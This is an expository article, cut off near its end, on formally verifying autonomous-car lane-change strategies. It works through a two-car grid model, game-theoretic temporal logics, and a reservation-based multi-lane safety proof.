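# Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Change Strategies: Two-Car Highway Models and Real Traffic

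## A two-car highway model and what it means to check it

Formal verification uses mathematics to determine whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have applied it for decades to computer chips, communication protocols and device drivers. Researchers in automated driving apply it to strategies. A strategy is a rule that gives a car's next move for every possible situation or history. Motorway lane changes are a natural subject because the car has to find a gap among other moving cars, and at 100 km/h it has little time to correct a wrong choice.

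A road test or simulation run covers one sequence of events, while verification covers every sequence the model allows, including those nobody thought to test. Verification does not cover anything the model leaves out, so the practical question is when a result about the model also holds on a real road.

The main automatic method is model checking, which searches all reachable states of a finite model to decide whether a stated property holds. If the property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of states that violates it. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Joseph Sifakis in France developed the method in the early 1980s, and they shared the 2007 Turing Award for it. Their award lecture, *Model Checking*, describes earlier verification as writing proofs by hand, which worked for small programs but did not scale to large ones.

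A model of driving has to include more than one decision-maker. In *Formal Verification of Strategies for Autonomous Driving*, Hamarneh proposes treating traffic as a game in which all cars choose their actions at the same time and the next state depends on all their choices. The two-car model below is a game of this kind, simplified enough to work through with pencil and paper.

### The two-car model

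Cars A and B drive in the same direction on a road with a left and a right lane. Time advances in steps of 1 s. The state consists of each car's lane and speed, and A's lead over B, which is measured in cells of 5 m and ranges from −3 (A is behind) to 3 (A is ahead). A car is either slow, at 25 m/s (5 cells per step), or fast, at 30 m/s (6 cells per step).

Each car has 2 possible lanes and 2 possible speeds, and there are 7 possible leads, so the model has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 7 = 112 states. In 8 of these, the cars occupy the same cell (same lane, lead 0, any of the four speed combinations). In another 8, they are abreast (different lanes, lead 0).

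At every step both cars choose at once among four moves: keep, faster, slower, and change lane while holding speed. That makes 16 pairs of moves. "Faster" does nothing for a car that is already fast, and "slower" nothing for one that is already slow. A new speed takes effect in the same step, so the lead changes by

new lead = old lead + A's new speed − B's new speed,

with speeds in cells per step and the result held between −3 and 3. The two speeds differ by one cell at most, so the lead never moves by more than one cell in a step. Three transitions worked by hand:

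| State before | A's move | B's move | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left, B right, lead 0, both slow | faster | keep | A left, B right, lead 0 + 6 − 5 = 1, A fast, B slow |
| A left, B right, lead 1, A fast, B slow | change lane | keep | both right, lead 1 + 6 − 5 = 2, A fast, B slow |
| both right, lead −1, A fast, B slow | keep | keep | both right, lead −1 + 6 − 5 = 0: same cell |

The first two rows together describe the ordinary end of an overtaking manoeuvre, in which A draws ahead and moves in front of B. The third row describes a rear-end collision.

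Limiting the lead to 3 keeps the model finite, but a lead of 3 then stands for three cells or more. If A is 200 m ahead and slow while B is fast, the model still puts the lead at 2 after one step, so it brings distant cars together much too soon.

Researchers accept distortions of this kind because a planner's first decisions don't depend on exact coordinates. On a motorway, it first has to choose which lane to take and whether to go ahead of or behind a given car. There are few possible arrangements, so a program can search them before working out exact positions. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) bases its grid-based logic on the same reasoning. Precision can be added later, as in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026), which generates test scenarios on a grid with cells one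 metre long and one lane wide. Time advances in steps of, for example, one second, and cars have whole-number speeds and move at most one lane per step. A separate motion planner then turns each grid plan into a path that a simulated car can drive, and a monitor rejects runs that no longer match the intended scenario.

The choice of cell size depends partly on the model's purpose. Traffic physicists have used grids since 1992, when Kai Nagel and Michael Schreckenberg simulated traffic with 7.5 m cells (summarised in *Fuzzy cellular model for on-line traffic simulation*, 2011). *A Novel Method for Lane-change Maneuver in Urban Driving* (2022) puts the average passenger car at about 5 m and uses 10 m cells to leave a car room to act. The two-car model uses 5 m cells, so two average-length cars in one lane with a lead of 1 are bumper to bumper, which the model does not count as a collision.

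The time step is just as coarse. Nagel, Wolf and colleagues (1997), in *Two-lane traffic rules for cellular automata*, note that one update of their grid corresponds to about a second, while a real lane change takes about three. The two-car model has the same flaw, since a car changes lanes in a single step.

### Transition systems, properties and counterexamples

A transition system consists of a set of states, a rule for which states can follow which, and labels for the facts that hold in each state. The two-car model is a transition system with labels such as "A is in the right lane" or "the cars share a cell". A laptop can go through all 112 × 16 = 1,792 combinations of a state and a pair of moves in an instant. Emerson and his co-authors consider plain enumeration adequate for up to about a million states, and compact encodings of the state graph have made it possible to check systems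 with more than 10^120 states.

Properties come in two main kinds. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, such as "the cars never share a cell". A progress property, usually called liveness, is a statement that something good eventually happens, such as "A eventually reaches the right lane". Researchers write both in temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually".

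A small example shows how a finite search can establish something about endless driving. Suppose neither car ever changes lane, but each is free to choose its speed. A starts on the left and B on the right, abreast and slow. The first step can produce four combinations of speeds, so the checker has found 4 states after one round, including the starting state. It has found 12 after two rounds, 20 after three and 26 after four. The fifth round finds no new states, so the search stops. In all 26 states the cars are in different lanes, so they never share a cell, however long they drive.

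The progress property "A eventually reaches the right lane" fails under the same rule because both cars can choose "keep" forever. Emerson and colleagues describe the general form of counterexamples to progress as a path that ends in a loop where the wanted event never occurs. A strategy that does nothing is often safe, so a safety proof alone gives a carmaker little evidence that a strategy is useful.

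If the cars may change lane again, the model is no longer safe. From the same start, A changes lane while B keeps its lane, and both end in the right lane with lead 0, so the checker finds a one-step counterexample. Most of the work in verifying a driving strategy is finding rules between these extremes that prevent the collision and still let the car make progress.

Temporal logic distinguishes what is inevitable, because it happens along every future, from what is possible, because it happens along at least one. In the bare model, A can reach the right lane, but this is not inevitable because nothing requires any car to change lanes. A proof about a strategy usually has to establish that something is inevitable, while a plan only requires that it be possible.

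### A first check: swapping lanes

A model checker can also find plans. The user claims that the goal can never be reached, and any counterexample the checker finds is a sequence of states that reaches it. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses this method on a grid map. The vehicle must eventually reach a goal region and always avoid obstacles. The paper gives the negation of this requirement to the model checker NuSMV, which returns the shortest counterexample. A numerical optimiser then computes accelerations that follow that path.

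*Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and colleagues, 2023) applies the same inversion to a similar model, which has three cars on three lanes, steps of 1 s and single-step lane changes, but uses real numbers for positions and speeds. Goyal and colleagues wrote 144 statements of the form "the other two cars never take up this arrangement around the tested car and then that one". The checker refuted all of them, in under ten seconds each on average, and each counterexample gave a scenario. Even a reasonable model can produce counterexamples that a simulator doesn't reproduce. When the team replayed the scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA from three starting offsets, only 81 came out as planned from at least one offset. The tested car's speed varied by about 1 m/s in CARLA, though the model held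 it constant, and simulated cars accelerated at up to 12 m/s², though the model allowed only 5.6.

The two-car model gives a starker example. Cars A and B start abreast and slow, with A on the left and B on the right, and we want a plan in which they exchange lanes without ever ending a step in the same cell. We give the checker the claim that no such run exists, and it finds a counterexample in one step. Both cars change lanes while holding a speed of 5 cells a step, so the new lead is 0 + 5 − 5 = 0. A is now on the right and B on the left, still abreast, and the model never records them in the same cell.

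On a real road the cars would have collided, because both travel 25 m during that second and halfway through it both straddle the lane marking at the same point along the road. The checker's result is still correct, since it was asked only about the ends of steps and the model contains nothing in between.

People who plan paths for warehouse robots know this failure well. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, call it a swapping conflict. Write π_A[x] for A's location after x steps and π_B[x] for B's. A swapping conflict occurs when

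π_A[x+1] = π_B[x] and π_B[x+1] = π_A[x].

A plan with no shared cells, or vertex conflicts, can still contain swaps, in which two agents exchange cells in one step. The literature varies on which conflicts a valid plan may contain, so a paper should specify the ones it allows. Most search-based planners forbid swaps, but some work on robots that can hand their loads to each other permits them.

On a motorway, the definition misses the drive-through if locations are fixed cells of road. A moves from the left lane to a cell 25 m further on in the right lane, while B moves the same distance forward from the right lane to the left, so neither enters the cell that the other has just left. The definition applies only if locations are measured relative to the traffic, in a frame moving at 25 m/s. The two-car model does roughly this, because it stores one car's lead over the other instead of two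 positions.

Forbidding swaps alone would still allow a car to steer into the car beside it. Suppose both cars are fast and abreast, and A changes lane while B chooses "slower". The new lead is 0 + 6 − 5 = 1, so A ends the step directly in front of B, with no shared cell and no swap, although it began by steering into B's side. **From here on, a collision in the two-car model means either that the cars end a step in the same cell or that a car begins a lane change while the cars are abreast.** This rules out 7 of the 16 pairs of moves in each of the 8 abreast states, namely those in which at least one car changes lane.

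Traffic modellers adopted a similar restriction early. In the grid model of *Two Lane Traffic Simulations using Cellular Automata* (Rickert, Nagel and colleagues, 1995), a car may change lanes only if the other lane has enough free cells ahead and behind, and a car directly alongside always blocks the move. The model still produced other artefacts. When dense traffic starts out all in one lane, every car finds someone ahead and the other lane empty. Because all the cars decide at once from the same snapshot, they all change lanes in the same step, then all move back in the next, and keep switching for a long time. Rickert and his co-authors made each lane change go ahead only with probability one half, which cut back-and-forth changes about fivefold.

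Newer models still commonly use conditions that check only the ends of steps. In Goyal and colleagues' model, the rule against crashes requires that, in every state, any two cars be more than 7 m apart or in different lanes. By itself, that rule would let two cars alongside each other swap lanes in a single step.

With the corrected rule, the shortest plan for exchanging lanes takes two steps. In the first, A chooses "faster" while B keeps its speed, which puts A one cell ahead. In the second, both change lanes, A at 6 cells a step and B at 5, so A finishes 2 cells ahead. The plan works equally well with B drawing ahead. Halfway through the second step the lead is 1.5 cells, or 7.5 m, so two 5 m cars cross with 2.5 m between them. The cars do not touch, but no sensible driver would accept that gap at 100 km/h.

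The corrected rule does not catch every contact between steps. Suppose A is on the left, one cell ahead and slow, while B is on the right and fast, and both change lane. A's lead falls from 1 cell to 0. The cars are not abreast at the start and share no cell at the end, yet halfway across they overlap by 2.5 m. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) describes a remedy from robotics that tests the robots' actual shapes for overlap at the middle of each move as well as at its ends. That test would reject this plan and the original drive-through, though it can still miss a brief contact earlier or later in the step. The two-car model keeps the simpler rule because a reader can apply it by hand, but the midpoint test is also worth running on any plan in which both cars change lane in the same step.

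## What one car can guarantee and what two can achieve together

The two-step plan for exchanging lanes works only if B follows it. A's software does not control B, so its designers need to know what A can achieve when B does something else. They can state this question precisely using game theory and temporal logic. In the two-car model, the answer depends on which car chooses which moves and on what A may assume about B.

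### Strategies, joint strategies and guarantees

The usual formal setting is the concurrent game structure. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) defines it as a transition system with an initial state, a set of players and a set of moves for each player, in which the players' combined choice determines the next state. The two-car model fits this definition, with the cars as the players. "Concurrent" means that neither car sees the other's move before choosing its own.

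A history is the sequence of states up to now, and a strategy is a function from histories to moves. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. For A, such a strategy is a table with 112 rows, and there are 4^112 (about 10^67) possible tables. A deterministic strategy always makes the same move after the same history, while a randomised one gives each move a probability. All the strategies in this section assume exact knowledge of the state, which real sensors cannot provide.

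Some tasks are possible only with memory. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, gives the example of two warehouse robots that carry pallets together from two loading bays while other traffic sometimes blocks the aisle. Both bays must be served again and again. No pair of memoryless strategies can guarantee this, because if the robots' choices are fixed, the traffic can keep one bay from being served. The robots can guarantee it if they remember which bay they served last.

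A joint strategy gives each car in a group its own strategy. Its outcomes are all the runs that can still occur when those cars follow it and everyone else moves freely. This separates three claims that everyday language runs together:

- A good result is *possible* if at least one run of the model leads to it.
- Two cars can *bring it about together* if they have a joint strategy whose outcomes all lead to it.
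- One car can *secure it alone* if it has a strategy that leads to it whatever the other car does. A property that a car secures in this way is a guarantee.

In the two-car model, the cars can together bring about any possible outcome, because a joint strategy fixes every move and leaves a single run. This would not hold with a third car, because A and B could have a plan that works if that car holds its speed but no joint strategy that works if it changes speed.

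### Alternating-time temporal logic

Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman built these distinctions into alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). It adds to the "always" and "eventually" of temporal logic a pair of double brackets that name the players who choose a strategy. The basic safety guarantee for car A is

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬collision

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". In words: A has a strategy under which no collision ever happens, whatever B does. With F for "eventually", the lane exchange becomes

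⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F (A right ∧ B left)

or: A and B have a joint strategy under which, at some point, A is on the right and B on the left. With nobody named in the brackets, the formula means that the property is inevitable.

Labels describe states, but beginning a lane change while abreast of the other car is an event. A checker therefore has to store one extra bit in the state to record whether this has happened.

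### Four verdicts for a car that wants the right lane

Cars A and B start side by side at low speed, with A on the left and B on the right. A's goal is to move into the right lane.

**Together, the cars can exchange lanes in two steps.** The plan already worked out, in which A first speeds up, proves this. If the goal is only for A to reach the right lane, it is enough that B does not speed up in the first step. A is then one cell ahead and fast, and it can move over whatever B does. The formula assumes that the cars have agreed on a plan. In an equally good plan, B speeds up and A moves in behind. If each car follows the plan in which it speeds up, they stay abreast.

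A cannot rule out a collision on its own, because B can steer into A in the first step and none of A's four moves prevents it. A model checker can establish this without trying 10^67 strategies. It starts from all states that are not yet collisions and repeatedly discards those from which the other side can force a bad step. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli solve their safety games this way. Here the first pass removes the 8 states where the cars share a cell, and the second removes the 8 where they are abreast. The third removes nothing, because in each of the remaining 96 states A is either ahead or behind and can stay there by driving fast or slow respectively.

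A therefore has an unconditional guarantee from most of the model's states, though not from this starting state. It depends on the cars having the same two speeds. If B could also drive at 7 cells a step, it could catch A from behind, and A would have to guess which lane B would use.

**With one assumption about B, A can exclude collisions.** The assumption is that B never begins a lane change while the cars are abreast. A limit of this kind on the other driver's conduct, on which a proof relies, is a duty assumption. In a game structure it takes the form of a shorter list of moves. B simply has no "change lane" move in the 8 abreast states, and the abreast states are then no longer lost. A follows three rules:

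- never change lane while abreast;
- drive fast when ahead;
- drive slow when behind.

While the cars are abreast, neither changes lane, so they cannot end up in the same cell. Once A is ahead and fast, its new lead is the old lead plus 6 minus B's speed. B's speed is 5 or 6, so the lead never shrinks. The same argument with the signs reversed applies when A is behind and slow. A can get ahead only by driving fast and fall behind only by driving slow, so from this start it already has the right speed and may change lane whenever the cars are not abreast.

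The three rules leave A considerable freedom, which designers can use to pursue other goals. Schmuck (2025) describes such a two-layer design for interacting vehicles and robots, in which strategy templates ensure the long-term goals are met and a fast planner handles the moment-to-moment interaction.

**Even with the duty assumption, no deterministic strategy can guarantee A the right lane.** Suppose A has such a strategy, and let B make the same move as A after every history. The cars start at the same speed, so identical moves keep the lead at 0 forever. A could then leave its lane only by changing while abreast of B, which is a collision. This argument doesn't require B to predict A's moves, because a guarantee must hold however B drives, including when B happens to copy A.

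Under the duty assumption, A can guarantee "no collision", and it can guarantee "reach the right lane" by steering straight into B, but no single strategy guarantees both. Najib proves a result of the same form for a temporal goal combined with a long-run performance target. Separate proofs of safety and progress therefore do not show that a car can guarantee both unless they are about the same strategy.

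B cannot guarantee the opposite outcome either, because A can defeat any fixed deterministic strategy of B's by choosing the other speed. Each car would benefit from knowing the other's move in advance, but the rules don't give either car that information.

### Tossing a coin

A can escape the deadlock by tossing a coin at every step while the cars are abreast to decide whether to change speed. Whatever B does, the speeds then differ with probability 1/2, in which case the lead becomes 1 or −1 and A changes lane in the next step. On average, A needs 2 tosses and reaches the right lane after 3 steps. The chance that it is still waiting after n steps is 1/2^(n−1), or about one in a thousand after 11 steps. A reaches the right lane with probability 1, but this is weaker than "inevitable" in plain temporal logic, because the coin could fall the wrong way forever and plain temporal logic counts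 that run as a failure. The three safety rules hold however the coin falls.

The same number comes out of a small matrix game. Let V be the expected number of steps A still needs while abreast.

| | B drives slow | B drives fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives slow** | still abreast: 1 + V | A falls behind, then moves over: 2 |
| **A drives fast** | A draws ahead, then moves over: 2 | still abreast: 1 + V |

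A wants the entry to be small and B wants it to be large. Each does best by choosing each of its rows or columns half the time, which gives V = ½(1 + V) + ½ · 2, so V = 3. If A chooses this way, B cannot make the average wait longer than 3, and if B does, A cannot make it shorter.

PRISM-games, a model checker from the universities of Oxford, Glasgow and Birmingham, automates this calculation. In *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020), Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues extended it to concurrent stochastic games, in which players move simultaneously and chance may affect the next state. Properties are written in rPATL, a probabilistic version of ATL with rewards. A's goal becomes

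⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥1 [ ¬collision U (A right ∧ ¬collision) ]

where U means "until". In words: A has a strategy under which, with probability 1, it gets to the right lane without a collision on the way, whatever B does. For goals with no time limit the tool approximates the answer by solving a matrix game in each state over and over. For V, starting from 0, the successive values are 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on towards 3.

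The published algorithms apply to a variant of stopping games, which with probability 1 reach a point after which nothing relevant can change. Without a step limit, the two-car model does not meet this condition, because the cars can stay abreast forever if neither gives way. Ending every run after 60 steps makes the model meet the condition, but gives A a chance of failure of about 2 in 10^18.

Earlier versions of the tool handled only games in which the players take turns, and taking turns would change the result in the two-car model. If B moved second, it would see A's speed and match it every time, so A would never get in. If A moved second, it would always be in the right lane after two steps. A model that lets one car react instantly to the other can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic about the lane change, depending on which car reacts.

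A needs the coin only because B may be an opponent. If B instead picks its speed at random with equal odds, A can hold a steady 25 m/s and still get in after 3 steps on average. This case is a Markov decision process, a model with one decision-maker and a random environment. The review *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2022) by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker notes that memoryless deterministic strategies are enough in such models for goals such as reaching a target.

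The formula also ignores passenger comfort. Under the coin toss, a car that switches between 25 and 30 m/s from one second to the next accelerates or brakes at 5 m/s², which few passengers would tolerate. The proof shows that some strategy works, but a carmaker would still want a more comfortable one.

### Comparing strategies: strategy logic and the Karlsruhe traffic games

ATL can state that a good strategy exists, but it cannot refer to that strategy again afterwards. Strategy logic can. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced it for two-player games in which the players take turns, and Fabio Mogavero later extended it to concurrent games. The safety guarantee reads

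⟪x⟫ y (A, x) (B, y) G ¬collision

The formula means that there is a strategy x such that, for every strategy y, no collision ever happens if A follows x and B follows y. This is the same claim as the ATL formula above, but the strategies are now written as the variables x and y. *Exact Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem for Strategy Logic* (2026) defines the binding (A, x) as an instruction that assigns player A the strategy stored in x, and a formula can assign the same strategy more than once.

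The formula ⟪x⟫ (A, x) (B, x) F (A right) is true if there is one strategy that gets A into the right lane when both cars follow it. If the formula also rules out collisions, it is false in the two-car model, because identical moves keep the cars side by side. A fleet running identical software could have the same problem if its rule did not distinguish one car's position from the other's.

Strategy logic can also express that A has a best strategy, meaning a strategy x that reaches the goal against every strategy y of B for which some strategy x′ of A would reach it. No deterministic strategy in the two-car model is best in this sense. Whatever x A chooses, it fails if B copies x, but a strategy that chose the other speed in the first step would have succeeded against the same B.

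Comparison is the main purpose of the research plan that Hamarneh set out in 2023 at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Developers have published many driving algorithms, and he wanted a formal way to rank them by measures such as energy use or travel time. The plan builds its states from a spatial logic for lanes and develops the traffic game in three stages:

1. A finite number of cars on a finite map. Every car knows the whole traffic situation and every other car's destination, and all strategies are deterministic.
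2. Each driver gets a cognitive profile with parameters such as aggressiveness and confidence. Others use it to predict the driver's next move, and strategies become randomised.
3. Cars enter and leave at any step, so there is no limit on the number of cars or states. Each driver knows only its own view, the road network and its own destination.

The two-car model is a small instance of the first stage.

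Hamarneh proposes two ways of comparing strategies. The first averages the measure over what may happen next if the car follows the strategy in a given state, then adds up these averages for all states. The second follows the strategy from the initial state to the destination and averages the measure over all the paths that may result. He illustrates the second with a choice between two routes that differ only when compared over the whole journey.

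The two methods can disagree, as the two-car model shows. The number of steps A drives fast is a rough measure of fuel use. Summed over all 112 states, a strategy that always drives slow scores 0, while one that drives fast only when ahead scores 48, because A is ahead in 48 states. But if A starts abreast and slow, it can never get ahead by driving slow, so the two strategies make exactly the same moves on every path. The first method, summing over all states, counts situations that a strategy never enters, which is useful when the starting point is unknown but misleading when it is known.

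Both methods also use averages, which can hide a bad worst case. Najib's logic instead requires a level of performance on every run. In the warehouse example, a finished delivery gives its bay 4 points, and every blocked or failed attempt takes 1 point from both bays. However the traffic behaves, the two robots can guarantee each bay a long-run average of 1/3 point per step, which is the highest level they can guarantee to both. Najib also points out that standard strategy logic has no terms for such quantities. It can refer to two strategies, but comparing their energy use, as Hamarneh does, would require extending the logic.

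Work since 2023 has concentrated on the game model. *It's Safe to Play While Driving* (Schwammberger and Hamarneh, 2024) moved from the spatial logic towards traffic games. Later that year, Hamarneh's *Hybrid Games with Triggers* turned to hybrid games, in which positions change continuously and players act at particular moments. Properties of such games are often undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle them in every case. Hamarneh therefore has each player declare a trigger, a condition under which it will act next. A car's trigger might be that the free space ahead has shrunk to its braking distance. The game can then jump from one trigger to the next instead of advancing in fixed steps.

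*Trigger-Based Discretization of Hybrid Games for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hamarneh and Schwammberger, 2025) develops this in full. A player has a winning strategy in the resulting discrete game exactly when it has one in the hybrid game. When several triggers fire together, the 2024 version picks one player at random, while the 2025 version lets all of them act, which the paper argues is closer to how real vehicles behave.

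In a continuous-time model, a player could avoid a collision by acting infinitely often within a single second, so that time never reaches the moment of the collision. The two-car model prevents this by using fixed time steps. In continuous time, the winning condition must rule it out, so a player wins only if it reaches its goal while time keeps advancing, or if time stalls and, from some point on, the player is not responsible for the stall.

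The 2024 paper calls the resulting check decidable. But its discrete game has a countable state space, which can still be infinite, and the kind of search used on the two-car model is guaranteed to end only when there are finitely many states. The 2025 paper uses three warehouse robots as its running example and states its winning conditions in ATL\*, a more flexible form of ATL, instead of strategy logic. Its two stated contributions are the game with triggers and the translation into a discrete game. Neither covers cognitive profiles or the ranking of driving strategies, which were the original aim.

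### Equilibria: between cooperation and hostility

A guarantee treats the other driver as an opponent and a joint strategy treats them as a partner, but most drivers are neither. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) illustrates the problem with assuming hostility by imagining that all drivers conspire to kill the passenger of a self-driving car, in which case the most rational strategy is to leave the car locked in the garage. Rational verification instead gives the other players their own goals and examines what happens when everyone pursues their goals.

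The standard tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Suppose A scores 1 if it reaches the right lane and no collision ever happens, and B scores 1 if no collision ever happens. If A speeds up and then moves over while B keeps its speed, both cars score 1, so neither has a reason to deviate. This equilibrium needs no duty assumption, because B gains nothing by steering into A.

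In a second equilibrium, both cars begin a lane change in the first step and both score 0. Neither can improve its score by changing only its own strategy, because the other car's lane change would still cause a collision. So "A reaches the right lane" is true in some equilibria and false in others, and a claim about rational drivers has to specify which equilibria it covers. EVE, another tool for games without chance, can check whether a property holds in some equilibrium or in all of them.

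PRISM-games handles this problem by looking for an equilibrium with the highest total score, which here is 2 instead of 0. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) gives an economic example with the same structure. Three players hold 10 euros each and may pay none, half or all of it into a common pot, which is tripled and shared equally. The game has one equilibrium where nobody pays in and the total profit is 0, and another where everybody pays in everything and the total profit is 60. The paper also extends the tool from two groups with separate goals to any number, which matters when a third car has its own goal. It was not known whether these games always have exact equilibria when the goals have no time limit, so for such goals the tool accepts strategies from which no player can gain more than a small amount ε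 by deviating.

Equilibrium results are weaker evidence than guarantees because they depend on B having the goals assumed in the model and on both drivers settling on the same equilibrium. Strangers driving at 100 km/h may meet neither condition, and we cannot determine by logic whether the assumed goals match those of human drivers.

### What checking costs

More expressive logics cost more to check. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli list the worst cases for players who remember the whole history:

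| Logic | What it adds | Worst-case cost | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | one group of players against the rest | polynomial | MCMAS |
| ATL\* | several temporal conditions on one strategy | doubly exponential | ATL\*AS |
| Strategy logic, one-goal fragment | named strategies, with a single goal at a time | doubly exponential | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
| Strategy logic, full | comparisons between named strategies | non-elementary | MCMAS-SLK |

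"Doubly exponential" means that the time can grow like 2^(2^n). "Non-elementary" means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials is enough to bound it.

These figures are less discouraging for driving than they look, because much of the computation depends on the length of the formula, and "no collision until A is in the right lane" is short. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report in their 2022 review that, for Markov decision processes, the computation required grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula but only polynomially with the size of the model. If the formula contains no nested temporal conditions, the computation grows linearly with its length.

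Limiting the players' memory also makes ATL\* easier to check. According to Najib, checking it for memoryless strategies needs only polynomial space, although some tasks, such as the warehouse robots', cannot be done without memory. Adding a performance target does not raise the worst-case complexity of checking ATL\* if there is only one quantity to track. With several quantities and unlimited memory, the complexity is still an open problem.

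## Agreeing on a lane change: cooperative protocols and their proofs

Two cars trying to swap lanes, or to move into the same gap, must agree on who goes first. No central planner controls both, so each needs a rule it can follow using only its own sensors and any messages it receives. A set of such rules that leads to a shared outcome is called a protocol. In game theory, a protocol is a joint strategy split into one part for each car.

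### Claim, check, reserve

Hilscher, Linker and colleagues (2011), in *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres*, described a motorway protocol that later researchers have tested, extended and derived automatically. Every car holds a reservation, which is the stretch of lane from its own position to the end of its braking distance. A car that wants to change lane goes through four stages:

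1. It claims a stretch of the same length in the next lane. A claim is like switching on the indicator, and the car does not move sideways yet.
2. It checks whether its claim overlaps another car's claim or reservation. If so, it withdraws the claim and stays in its lane.
3. If nothing overlaps, it turns the claim into a reservation within a fixed time, and from then on it holds space in both lanes. If an overlap appears before it has done so, it withdraws.
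4. It moves over, then gives up the reservation in its old lane.

The two-car model can illustrate this if each car reserves its own cell and the one in front. (A real car braking hard, at 8 m/s², needs about 39 m to stop from 25 m/s, which is eight cells and more than the model can represent.) Suppose A is in the left lane with a lead of 1 and wants to move right. Counting cells from B's position, A claims cells 1 and 2, while B has reserved cells 0 and 1. Both include cell 1, so A withdraws its claim. With a lead of 2, A claims cells 2 and 3, which B has not reserved, so A may change lane.

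If the cars are abreast, each car's claim overlaps the other's reservation, so neither can start a lane change. If both cars run the protocol, their software makes the duty assumption from the previous section true.

### A logic for lanes

Hilscher and colleagues wrote the controller's checks in a notation they designed for the purpose, Multi-Lane Spatial Logic (MLSL). A formula describes what one car has in view at one moment, which is a band of lanes reaching a fixed distance ahead and behind. The basic terms are *free* for empty road, re(c) for space that car c has reserved and cl(c) for space that c has claimed. Angle brackets mean "somewhere in view", and *ego* is the car whose view it is. The check in stage 2 looks for a conflict of this form:

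∃c : c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ cl(c))⟩

The formula means that another car, c, has reserved or claimed some of the space in view that I have claimed.

Another operator, chop (⌢), describes the order of stretches of road. The formula ⟨re(c) ⌢ free ⌢ cl(ego)⟩ means that, somewhere in view, c's reserved space is followed by free road and then ego's claim in the same lane. It identifies the car behind the gap that ego is trying to enter.

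These formulas contain no speeds or distances. Hilscher and colleagues first gave the logic a way to measure length, but found to their surprise that neither the controllers nor the proofs used it. The proof assumes, without modelling the physics, that a reservation is as long as the braking distance.

### Why reserved spaces never overlap

The safety property is

Safe ≡ ∀c, d : c ≠ d → ¬⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩

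or: no two cars ever have overlapping reservations. This is stricter than "no contact", because a car violates it as soon as it comes within its own braking distance of the car ahead. The theorem holds under three assumptions:

- The traffic starts in a safe state.
- Every car has a distance controller that keeps the reservations apart while time passes and cars accelerate or brake.
- Every car runs the lane-change controller.

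The proof is by induction on the number of events since the start. Before any event, the traffic is safe by assumption. Suppose it is safe after k events. If the next event is time passing or a car changing its acceleration, the distance controllers keep the traffic safe. Making or withdrawing a claim leaves all reservations as they were, and giving up a reservation only frees space. The remaining case is a car turning its claim into a reservation. The controller permits this only while the claim overlaps nothing, and by a lemma the new reservation covers exactly the space of the old claim. The new reservation therefore overlaps nothing, and the traffic is safe after k + 1 events.

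This argument covers any number of cars, although it never considers more than two at once. A search through all states, like the one on the two-car model, could not cover every number of cars. In 2017 Linker also examined the safety of these motorway scenarios with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof by computer.

The lane-change theorem relies on an assumption about distance controllers, which contains all the physics of braking and following. Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski separately connected this assumption to equations of motion in 2015.

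### What a car has to know about the others

The controller described so far needs what Hilscher and colleagues call perfect knowledge. Each car has to perceive the full reservation of every car in view, including the braking distance. A radar can measure where another car is, but the other car's braking distance also depends on its brakes, tyres and load.

Their second controller needs only the physical size of the other cars. A car ahead in the target lane causes no difficulty, because its braking distance extends forwards, away from the gap. A fast car behind is dangerous because its braking distance may reach into the gap, and the lane-changing car cannot perceive that distance. The lane-changing car therefore broadcasts a request. A car can act as helper if it is behind the gap in the target lane and is not changing lanes itself. It compares the claim with its own reservation, which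 it knows exactly, and answers yes or no. After a yes, it refuses any other car that asks to enter the same gap. If no answer comes within a set time, the lane-changing car checks for cars behind it in the target lane and goes ahead only if there are none.

| | Perfect-knowledge controller | Helper controller |
|---|---|---|
| Known about other cars | position, claims, reservations with full braking distance | the same, but with body length instead of braking distance |
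| Who approves the lane change | the lane-changing car | the helper, if there is one |
| Extra messages | none | request, yes or no, end of lane change |
| Extra assumption | none | each car's view reaches at least as far as the longest braking distance of any car |

The helper controller replaces a sensing requirement with a communication requirement. The proof of its safety theorem uses the same induction, but the helper's agreement replaces the part of the check that the lane-changing car cannot make.

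### Claiming and withdrawing for ever

A car that endlessly claims a lane and withdraws the claim still satisfies the safety theorem. Schwammberger (2018), in *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, looked for this behaviour by modelling the perfect-knowledge controller in UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. Her scenario has four lanes and three cars. Two of the cars overlap lengthwise and drive on either side of an empty lane, while the third is well clear of both. All three keep the same constant speed, so their relative positions along the road never change.

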